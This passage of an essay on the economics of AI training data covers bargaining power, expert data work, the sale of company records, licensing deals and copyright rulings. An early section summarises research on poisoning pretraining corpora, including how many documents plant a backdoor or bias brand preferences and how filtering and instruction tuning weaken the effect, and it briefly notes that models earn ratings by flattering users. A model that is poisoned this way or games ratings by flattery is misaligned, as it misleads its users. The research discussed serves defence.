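documents, where M is the number of other people's documents that already contain the pattern. The size of the corpus matters only if M grows with it. The table gives the number needed for a 90% guarantee when all the other documents point the wrong way.

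| Other people's documents with the pattern | Needed in a corpus of 1 million documents | Needed in a corpus of 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in total | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 91,000 | about 91 million |

A rare, distinct pattern stays in the first row however large the corpus becomes. How politely a model answers, or which side it favours in a national political dispute, belongs in the last row or beyond, because much other text affects it and that text grows with the corpus. Few groups could therefore supply a large enough share of the corpus to change common behaviour.

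The formula is for classifiers, so it is only a rough guide to language models. It implies that one document is enough when nobody else uses the pattern, but Souly and colleagues' models needed more than 100 documents. A real model evidently has to be trained on a pattern many times before it learns it.

Opinions on minor subjects seem to behave more like rare patterns. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 65 million parameters, about 260,000 tokens of this text raised the model's preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points. In a model 20 times as large, about 520,000 tokens raised it by 11.2 points, although their share of the corpus was only a tenth as large. Few web pages compare the two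 car makers, so there was little other text to offset the biased set.

### Facts known from a single source

The two people who wrote about a small town's history face no competition, but it is hard for them to get the model to learn their account because they may have written 20 pages rather than 250.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that repeating facts may not be enough for a model to learn them. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested how many a model could recall. When the biographies were 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, recall began to climb. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces loss the most, which leaves out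 facts that appear too rarely.

The necessary share falls as models grow, which helps writers on obscure subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50. They scored the answers from 0 to 1. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family. A larger model can therefore compensate for much of a topic's rarity. In *LMEnt* (2025), even a model with a billion parameters learned some facts that had appeared no more than ten times, though it forgot some that had appeared over a thousand times.

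For the largest models, the problem may instead be recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that they store rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but are worse at recalling them. Such a model might contain the town's history and still not produce it when someone asks.

A developer can help a model remember a small number of documents by rephrasing them. Gu and colleagues found that adding compact rewrites of the biographies made models remember many more of them. Synthetic data can thus give a sole source more influence over a model's behaviour, even when the source is wrong, while reducing what its authors could charge.

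### Propaganda and later training

Propagandists can exploit a lack of competing text more easily than most contributors, because they can pay people or use software to write as many pages as they need. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on other people's websites, to avoid interfering with real sites, and estimated that about 0.13% of attempted comments would end up in a training corpus. That rate is low, but automated commenting is cheap. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little online text to be especially exposed, because a campaign could more easily supply a large share of the corpus.

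Filtering removed most of the planted comments without identifying them as propaganda. The filters discarded about 95% of the pages with planted comments that reached them, and about 93% of pages with ordinary comments. Rewriting the text with a model removed artificial patterns like those that trigger gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip out comments or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Both measures would also reduce the influence of the many honest people who contribute to the web mainly by commenting.

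Instruction tuning, the later training in which a model learns to answer as an assistant, was a stronger defence. After pretraining, Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company by up to 19 percentage points more than an unaffected model did. After instruction tuning, less than 3 points remained at the highest dose. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. The tuning data contained nothing designed to counter the campaign, so the developer did not need to know about it. It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive.

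Some effects of pretraining do last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding writing that portrayed AI systems favourably made models score better on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The improvement survived post-training, and these models did better than models that had only the post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers a possible reason: post-training may not change behaviour that a model treats as consistent with its pretraining. If so, contributors have the best chance of lasting influence when they push a model in a direction its developer favours or does not mind, which makes that influence worth having but of little use as a threat.

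### Objections to damaging a model

A hidden pattern is also a poor threat in negotiations. A group that wants concessions has to convince the developer that the pattern exists, and the developer can then look for it. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have an advantage because they move second and can inspect both the corpus and the finished model. Once someone finds 250 documents, deleting them takes almost no effort, although a model already trained on them may need further training.

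People who deliberately corrupt a company's model take a considerable legal risk. They could face claims for breach of contract if they agreed to the company's terms, and possibly prosecution under computer-misuse laws. Someone who only publishes their honest opinion on their own website faces much less legal risk, even if they hope a model will learn from it.

The moral objection is that corrupted answers harm users who have done nothing to the contributors. Coordinated editing can also hurt bystanders without damaging the model. If an employer interviews ten applicants and one gets onto the list because of a mark that group members share, another applicant loses a place. The case for collective action is stronger when members correct a real error, such as a classifier that keeps overlooking a skill they have. Supporters of such methods, including Karan and colleagues, accept that malicious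 groups could also use them.

Publishing accurate material openly avoids most of these objections. A patients' group that writes clear pages about a rare disease may change models' answers about the disease without deceiving anyone, and developers have little reason to filter the pages out.

### Rules and examples that developers choose

Small sets of documents influence a model most reliably when its developer selects them. These include written rules for the model's conduct, example answers, and documents that describe the values it should have. They make up a tiny part of the training data, but the developer can use them late in training, repeat them, and test whether they work. An outside group that wants to influence a model this way has to persuade the developer, but it doesn't have to get documents past a filter or outweigh the rest of the training data.

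In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers during training. They compared a model trained on the public's list with a model trained on one written by Anthropic's staff.

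The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The public's model showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. A thousand people had changed a model's behavior with a document of a few pages, which none of them could have done by adding the same pages to a pretraining corpus.

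But Anthropic's researchers and their partners controlled each step. They decided whom to invite, supplied the first statements for people to vote on, removed some submissions, merged others and reworded the rest as principles. Anthropic also decided how to use the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

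OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge possible answers from a model, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

Neither group of participants had any bargaining power. If they had refused to take part, each company would have used its existing rules, so its outside option was almost as good as a deal. Companies may still have good reasons to listen to such groups, such as public trust or a wish to find their own mistakes, but they can stop whenever they like. A group would have more secure influence over the rules if a law required developers to consult it, or if it had data that a developer needed and provided it only in exchange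 for a say in the rules.

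## Paying experts for data made to order

Developers can easily do without members of the public who comment on a model's rules. They depend more on the doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals who produce much of their post-training data. Developers cannot copy this work from the web, because it doesn't exist until somebody agrees to make it. If any individual contributors have strong bargaining power, these professionals should.

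### What developers buy

The simplest kind of made-to-order data is a question and an ideal response, both written by an expert. The model learns to imitate the response. Developers also pay people to compare or rate a model's answers. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes how OpenAI used such ratings to train ChatGPT. OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers people would like, then used its predictions to reward ChatGPT for producing them. But a model can also get good ratings through tricks such as flattering the user.

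Developers therefore pay experts to write grading rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. In one example from a medical benchmark published by OpenAI, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

To train on a rubric, a developer has the model write several answers, and a grader, usually another model, checks each one against the rubric's criteria. Suppose all 19 criteria count equally and four answers meet 8, 10, 12 and 14 of them. The average is 11, so training makes answers like the two above it more likely and answers like the two below it less likely. A doctor writes the rubric once, but the developer can grade any number of answers with it and reuse it for later models.

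Rubric writers told The Verge that a rubric can easily take 10 hours or more to write. Industry insiders said that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. At $50 an hour, 100,000 ten-hour rubrics would cost $50 million in pay alone.

Developers also buy practice environments, simulated workplaces where agents (models that carry out tasks using software) learn by trial and error. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes companies that hire overseas programmers to copy websites such as DoorDash's, for about $20,000 a site. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Other environments imitate Slack, Gmail or accounting software. Professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what earns a reward.

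A builder can make a coding environment from a bug that a programmer once fixed. The builder restores the faulty version, asks the model to fix it, and runs the programmer's tests. The model earns a reward if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do. One automated project began with 450,000 past changes to openly licensed programs and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. The programmers had already published their code, so nobody had to pay them. Private code is scarcer, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to get it.

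### How much they spend

The best-known estimate of the market's size comes from *Feeding the machine*, which put developers' spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five companies. The figure combines rough guesses by investors and industry insiders, and The Verge warned that no good statistics exist. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME investigation that put spending at about $1 billion a year for each major developer, which would come to roughly $5 billion for five developers.

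Sellers' revenue provides another check on the $10 billion figure. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor, which recruits experts for developers, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million that year. Of its rivals, Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion in 2025, and Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Together these annual figures come to less than $4 billion, so smaller sellers and developers' own data teams would have to account for most of the $10 billion. Spending of several billion dollars is well supported, but $10 billion is less certain.

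Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the estimated revenue of data-labelling companies and compared it with the reported computing costs of leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The two totals cover different things. The revenue includes all the labelling companies' sales, to any customer, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs of selected models, leaving out experiments, other models and building data centres. But the estimate also omits people whom developers employ directly to produce data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how any one developer divides its budget.

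Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. This figure probably reflects Mercor's growth from almost nothing, which they say was the main cause. Scale and Surge alone had revenue of almost $1.9 billion in 2024. If the whole market had grown 88-fold to reach that level, it would have been worth about $21 million in 2023, which is implausible.

Zhu and Kang's case studies depend on an assumed price for each example. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computation to train its M1 model by reinforcement learning on 140,000 examples. At $100 each, those examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Human data would cost more than computation at any price above $3.57 an example. But the $14 million is an estimate of what the examples would have cost if people had labelled them, and some may have come from existing collections or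 other models.

### Why high spending does not mean high bargaining power

A developer can spend billions on data while paying each person little more than the minimum they would accept, if it buys enough hours of work. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised pay in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

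People may earn less than the advertised rate. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematicians who saw a rate of $50 an hour advertised but got only $25 an hour for reviewing other people's questions, which made up half of their tasks. They got nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly. At these rates, someone who spends ten hours reviewing and ten hours writing questions, including two hours on questions that earn nothing, would average $32.50 an hour.

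Some contributors earn good money. In an excerpt published by Longreads, Josh Dzieza mentions a playwright who made $10,000 a month. People with rare skills can choose between platforms, and refusing to work has an immediate effect. An author, by contrast, cannot take back a book that a developer has already copied.

Most experts are easier to replace. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, according to Contrary Research. beSpacific reports that about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week and that Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available. Suppose an hour of a writer's work is worth $200 to a developer that can't get it elsewhere, and the writer could earn $60 in another job. If they split the $140 gain equally, she gets $130. If AI has taken over the other job, she has no other earnings to fall back on, and an equal split gives her $100.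 If the developer can also hire an equally good writer for $40, hiring her saves it only $40, and she gets $20.

科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, describes Katya, a content marketer who lost work to AI. She let Mercor install monitoring software on her computer and joined hundreds of people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. Managers never told her whose model she was training, so she could not put pressure on the developer or judge what her work was worth to it.

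Such insecurity is part of the standard terms. In Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which offers $50 to $60 an hour, recruits are independent contractors and projects can end early. Pay can also fall. Some data labellers took a 24% cut shortly before the 2025 holidays. Workers in California have sued Scale and Surge over unpaid wages, and have also sued Surge over classifying them as contractors.

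The companies that hire these workers are in a weak position themselves, because they depend on a few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in early 2026 came from makers of AI models. Hornstein's *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear* points out the risk of a large customer switching to a rival. Appen, an Australian labelling company that got 80% of its revenue from five clients, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and late 2025. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, rival developers quickly moved their business elsewhere, though some later returned.

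Developers also try to keep prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen makers of environments partly to turn their work into a cheap, standard product. OpenAI has been building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins. It pays once for the websites its models practice on and can reuse them for later models, so the seller has to keep finding new things to build.

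Dzieza writes that "producing training data means working toward your own obsolescence", because each job lasts only until a model can imitate it. Daniel Kang told The Verge that if developers are right about the future, they will need less human data as models improve. In late 2025 The Verge reported that the opposite seemed to be happening, because developers were spending more on data than ever and improvements were coming from datasets made for increasingly specific uses. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public benchmarks covered only 208 of 923 American occupations. However, Mercor profits from filling such gaps, and developers may have private data for many of the rest. Even if the market keeps growing, demand for data from new fields does little to help people in fields where developers no longer need it.

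### Models as labellers and graders

Developers also use models to do some of the work they used to pay people for. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use between May and August 2024. The builders used models to write training examples, invent test questions and score answers. One produced expert-level mathematics and science examples without recruiting any mathematicians or scientists.

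Another participant worked on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Cybersecurity experts could take 45 minutes to produce one example, so a thousand could take 750 hours. An automated system cost far less. Other participants said their teams tested models every week and that people could not score so many answers in time.

The participants still relied on people to check the results, mostly by looking through samples. One asked a model for test prompts about different social identities and found that every response was about tacos, because a single example in the instructions had overridden the rest. A few teams asked doctors or safety specialists to check small samples. People also had to decide what made an example good, which many participants found difficult.

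These tasks take far fewer hours than writing or scoring every example, and companies may not pay for them even when they are needed. One participant said colleagues didn't want to do the checking because of urgent deadlines.

Customers can also lose a legal means of control when a company replaces their data with synthetic data. One participant said that the company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days and respond to people's requests about their data, but that a synthetic version did not have "those same encumbrances".

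Kapania and colleagues' interviews show what models could do in 2024, but not how many people lost work as a result. All 14 organisations were in the United States, and most of the builders worked with text. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics, though some companies were trying to automate the job. In September, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were still reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Some of these contained sensitive personal information.

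### Selling a company's internal records

Developers have also begun buying records of real work. Emails, chats and project files contain half-finished plans, misunderstandings and changes of mind that are hard to invent for a practice environment. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes how demand appeared suddenly in 2025 as developers reached the limits of public and synthetic data. A manager at Surge said one company's Slack history could be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined if the first company's conversations had more variety and depth.

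Many of the sellers are failed start-ups. Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency company, got about $25,000 for its code and expected another $15,000 or so for its workplace files. The broker, SimpleClosure, had handled more than 150 deals through its sales platform by October 2026. One of its clients, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, tickets and emails, according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that an earlier group of nearly 100 deals brought in over $1 million for founders, or about $10,000 per deal. International Business Times UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that some sales reach six figures, often without workers' knowledge.

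Companies that are still operating can sell access too. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes how Mercor looked for start-up executives who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Those executives can agree to a deal on behalf of the programmers who wrote the code.

In August 2026, Google outbid Mercor for the records of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying in May, and agreed to pay $10 million. The records include about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 20.6 million documents, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Lenders get paid first and executives get bonuses tied to the sale, while the workers who wrote the messages get nothing. The flight attendants' union objected that the data was confidential (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*).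 A court filing described the data as anonymized, according to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*, but removing names does not always hide who wrote a message. Google got approval for the purchase in November (Broderick, 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*).

Google's $10 million comes to about 1.7 cents per email or chat message. Divided equally among the 175,658 people in Spirit's employee records, it would give each person $57. The records may be worth more to Google than this price suggests, because a bankrupt airline has almost no other use for old messages and the price depends mainly on how much rival bidders offer. No developer has published a test of how much such records improve a model compared with the alternatives.

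Spirit's workers could not credibly threaten to withhold messages that their employer already had. Employees elsewhere would have more bargaining power if they negotiated over the sale of their messages while the company still needed them to work, through an employment contract or a union agreement.

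## What licensing deals and court rulings show about price

If scale and synthetic text have taken away the bargaining power of most contributors, developers should pay very little to license ordinary books, articles and pictures. Licence prices are a rough test of this claim, because most buyers and sellers keep their terms secret and some payments buy protection from a lawsuit as well as data.

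### Two surveys of deals

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. News organisations were the sellers in 26 of them, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 had a public price. Those prices add up to $677.3 million, excluding one that was quoted per book. Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data.

The $677.3 million includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million deal with OpenAI but only one year of the $60 million that Google pays Reddit annually, so it is neither annual spending nor the full value of the contracts. News Corp and the image library Shutterstock account for just over half of it. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI. Individuals get a share of revenue less often than the six revenue-sharing deals suggest, because the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata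 share revenue with news publishers. Jia and colleagues warn that public deals are probably larger than secret ones, and more often American and in English.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, listed 24 major transactions from 2020 to 2025 and found that seven pay the original creator. They write that the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but their table has a clear "no" for just nine. Some of the rest are unclear, and a few are not licences, such as Meta's purchase of nearly half of Scale AI. The two surveys also report different prices. For the health-data company Tempus, one lists $72.8 million and the other $200 million over three years.

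Both surveys support the view that aggregators get most of the money, but neither shows that scale or synthetic data is the reason. Reddit's users accepted terms that let the company license their posts, so Reddit would owe them nothing even if every model needed their posts. Organised workers have sometimes done better. Journalists at Le Monde get 25% of the paper's AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to pressure from the journalists' union.

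Their survey also gives prices for single works:

| Work | Reported price | Does the creator get a share? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction book (HarperCollins, sold to Microsoft) | $5,000 | Yes, half |
| Independent music track | €0.30–€2 | Yes |
| Minute of unpublished video | $1–$4 | Yes |
| Stock image (Freepik) | 2–4 cents | No |

At $5,000, the price of a book is surprisingly high. Tramel's estimates imply that a developer could generate a book's worth of synthetic text for less than a tenth of a cent, and removing one book from a large corpus has no measurable effect. If developers paid only for a book's marginal contribution, or for the cost of replacing its words, nobody would pay $5,000. But HarperCollins sold a group of titles together, and a group can be worth more than the sum of its books' marginal contributions. Microsoft was probably also paying to reduce its legal risk.

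### From training to answering questions

Rob Kelly, host of the podcast Media & the Machine, keeps a list of 99 licensing deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in about 40–50%, and retrieval is catching up.

These two figures measure slightly different things. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real decline may be smaller than it looks. Training's share can also fall while the number of training deals rises. Kelly himself thinks developers still have plenty left to train on.

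The shift fits substitution, the third premise of the erosion claim, because a developer that can make its own training text has less reason to buy it. But demand for retrieval would have grown anyway as more people asked chatbots about current events and products. For example, Digiday reports that Condé Nast and Hearst licensed their content to Amazon in July 2025 for its shopping assistant, Rufus.

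Fresh content is harder to replace than an archive, because a developer cannot already have a copy of future news and a model cannot generate an election result before the votes are counted. A publisher can also still threaten to cut off a live feed after delivering the first batch.

The Associated Press (AP), which counts votes across the United States, is in a particularly good bargaining position. MediaPost reports that OpenAI, which had earlier licensed the AP's stories for training, also bought access to the AP's vote counts through the 2028 elections. Anthropic became a customer in November 2026. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites Adweek's report that Claude used AP data on the night of the midterm elections. Neither Anthropic nor the AP disclosed the price or length of their agreement.

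Anthropic had relied on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Media executives said in August that the company had no plans to license news. Publishers had been blocking its crawlers, and IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) reports that this left Claude weak on time-sensitive questions. Blocking may have helped persuade Anthropic to negotiate, though the AP was selling something that few others could supply.

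Meta has licensed content more widely. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast's departing chief executive told staff about a multi-year agreement, according to two people familiar with the matter. Meta had signed seven such deals in December 2025. One of them, with People Inc., gives Meta unlimited access for a flat fee, so the publisher earns no more if Meta's assistant uses its articles more often. By contrast, *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, according to use.

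### Why buyers still set the price

Despite demand for fresh content, most publishers still have little say over what they earn. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, reports one explanation, that publishers' content overlaps, so an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe even if many cooks have published one.

Publishers also compete with copies of their own work, because data brokers scrape websites and resell the contents to AI companies, advertising agencies and investment firms. This market is worth about $1 billion, by one estimate. Pachal cites a report by DataDome, which sells bot protection, that scraping rose 185% in a year.

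Suppose one newspaper's reporting would add $1 million a month to a chatbot's earnings if the developer had no other news. If the paper and the developer split that gain equally, the paper gets $500,000. If the developer has already licensed a rival paper that provides 90% of the same value, the first paper adds only $100,000 and gets $50,000. If a broker then offers scraped copies of the first paper's pages for $20,000, a licence saves the developer only $20,000, and the paper gets $10,000. The developer's alternatives have reduced the paper's payment from $500,000 to $10,000, even though its reporting is as useful to the chatbot's users as before.

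A publisher might raise its price by blocking scrapers or suing them, but both cost money. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them.

Some sellers seek compensation in another form. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a chatbot user who asks about plumbers can become a paying lead for Yelp. Kelly expects the New York Times to accept something similar eventually, selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. Such deals would make publishers more dependent on the AI company, which would still control the product where customers find them.

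### Legal risk as bargaining power

The law can give contributors bargaining power even if their work makes no difference to a model. In the earlier example of a developer that can take data for free, the developer's outside option is 100 and the sellers get nothing. Now suppose that the sellers could sue. The developer's expected damages are

L = probability of losing × damages if it loses

If L is 20, a developer that copies the data without a deal can expect to end up with 80. The sellers can expect to win 20 in court, which becomes their outside option. The bargaining formula then gives

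price = 20 + ½ (100 − 80 − 20) = 20

The price equals L, so the value of a model built without the data, which was 40 in the example, doesn't affect it. Legal costs give both sides a reason to settle, but they don't change the price if they are the same for both sides. The data's usefulness matters again if L rises above 60, because the developer would then do better to leave the data out.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the clearest real case, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

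The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) points out that this is four times the $750 that courts most often award. Damages can reach $150,000 a work. Across all the works, awards of $750 would total about $360 million and awards of $150,000 about $72 billion, so Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum. L would be close to the amount Anthropic paid if it had an even chance of losing and the average award were about $6,000. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what odds the parties assumed, but the court noted that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing.

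The payment has almost nothing to do with how much each book contributed to a model. Every qualifying book earns the same amount, regardless of its length or sales. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. One novelist could therefore get $3,000 while another, whose book was equally useful, gets nothing because the publisher missed the registration deadline.

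The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic said neither pirated book collection was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. If that is true, the authors' bargaining power came entirely from how Anthropic acquired the books.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of each award, so the full award should be roughly $3,150. By default, a traditionally published author splits this equally with the publisher and gets about $1,575. An author in the HarperCollins deal got $2,500 for a licence agreed without a lawsuit.

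The settlement gives authors no continuing income. It releases claims about Anthropic's copying of the listed books up to August 2025, but authors can still sue over later conduct or Claude's outputs. Alsup also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under that ruling, a developer can avoid the legal risk by buying one copy of a book at the shop price, which earns the author a single royalty.

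### Court rulings and rules on training

Two days after Alsup's ruling on fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case in which Meta argued that a single book is worth almost nothing as training data. But he wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. The 13 authors who sued lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm, and the decision applies only to them. Alsup had rejected this theory of market harm, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors.

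The judges did agree that authors cannot count the loss of training fees as harm to their market. Chhabria considered such a claim circular, since authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. As a result, new licensing deals do little to strengthen authors' lawsuits in these courts, whereas under a different rule each deal would have been evidence against developers that had not paid.

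Neither ruling binds other judges, the October appeals ruling in the Westlaw case left generative AI undecided, and the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft continues. The US Department of Justice told the court in the Times case that training on publishers' content is fair use, but Pachal notes that it also conceded that an output which reconstructs and distributes a protected work may not be. Documents made public in September 2026 could help the Times show market harm. In one, the head of ChatGPT described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive, period". Legal risk may therefore be shifting, as the licences are, from training to answers that substitute for an article.

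British copyright law allows copying for text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, but a developer can avoid this restriction by training its models abroad. Getty Images sued the image-generation company Stability AI in London and had to drop its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks. Rightsholders who can sue only over training in Britain thus have little bargaining power against a company that trains elsewhere.

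The European Union allows commercial text and data mining of works that a company can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out by suitable means, such as a machine-readable notice. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. A publisher that opts out can sell permission to mine its works, because a developer that ignores the opt-out risks a lawsuit. Like blocking a crawler, opting out does little for people who post on websites they don't control.

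In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, over song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. The court treated memorised lyrics as copies and held that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover them.

If other courts follow this reasoning, owners whose data makes a small marginal contribution to a model could have stronger legal claims than owners whose data contributes more. When a famous song's lyrics appear on thousands of websites, removing one page makes no difference to a model, but the repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the words, which gives the song's owner a good legal claim. The owner of a text that appears only once may have supplied information found nowhere else but have no memorised passage to show a judge.

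### Payments for data and payments for legal safety

One way to separate the two motives is to check whether a developer keeps buying licences after its legal risk falls. Meta won the Kadrey case in June 2025, which should have made it less interested in licences if they only protected it from claims over training. It still signed its seven publisher deals that December, more likely because it wanted current material for its assistant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because news publishers could still have sued Meta, and answers that summarise the news carry separate legal risks.

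Other payments serve both purposes. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for its articles. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that the New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon was not a defendant, but it could see that the Times was willing to sue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list that deal at $20–25 million a year.

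Anthropic's agreement with the AP looks more like a payment for data, since no news publisher had sued the company and it needed information on a particular night. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the period before a share sale is a good time to reduce legal uncertainty. Kelly predicts that OpenAI will settle with the Times before its own share sale for the same reason.

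A change in the price of data can have many causes, and only some of them concern how much models need it:

| Possible cause | Effect on price | Has the model's need for the work changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text becomes a better substitute | Falls | Yes, it needs the work less |
| A court rules that copying for training is lawful | Falls | No |
| Scrapers sell the same pages more cheaply | Falls | No |
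| A court awards large damages for copying | Rises | No |
| More AI companies bid for exclusive rights | Rises | No |
| Users ask more questions about current events | Rises | Yes, it needs fresh reporting more |

Whether prices rise or fall therefore does not settle the erosion claim. The average price across deals is even less informative, because the mix of works and rights changes from year to year. If developers bought fewer expensive archives and more cheap feeds, the average would fall even if the price of each archive and feed stayed the same.

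News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta are the closest example of one seller making the same sale twice. Its 2024 agreement with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. These similar figures don't suggest that News Corp's bargaining power collapsed while synthetic data improved. But the comparison is imprecise because the OpenAI price includes credits for using OpenAI's software, the Meta figure is a maximum, and the two buyers may have acquired different rights.

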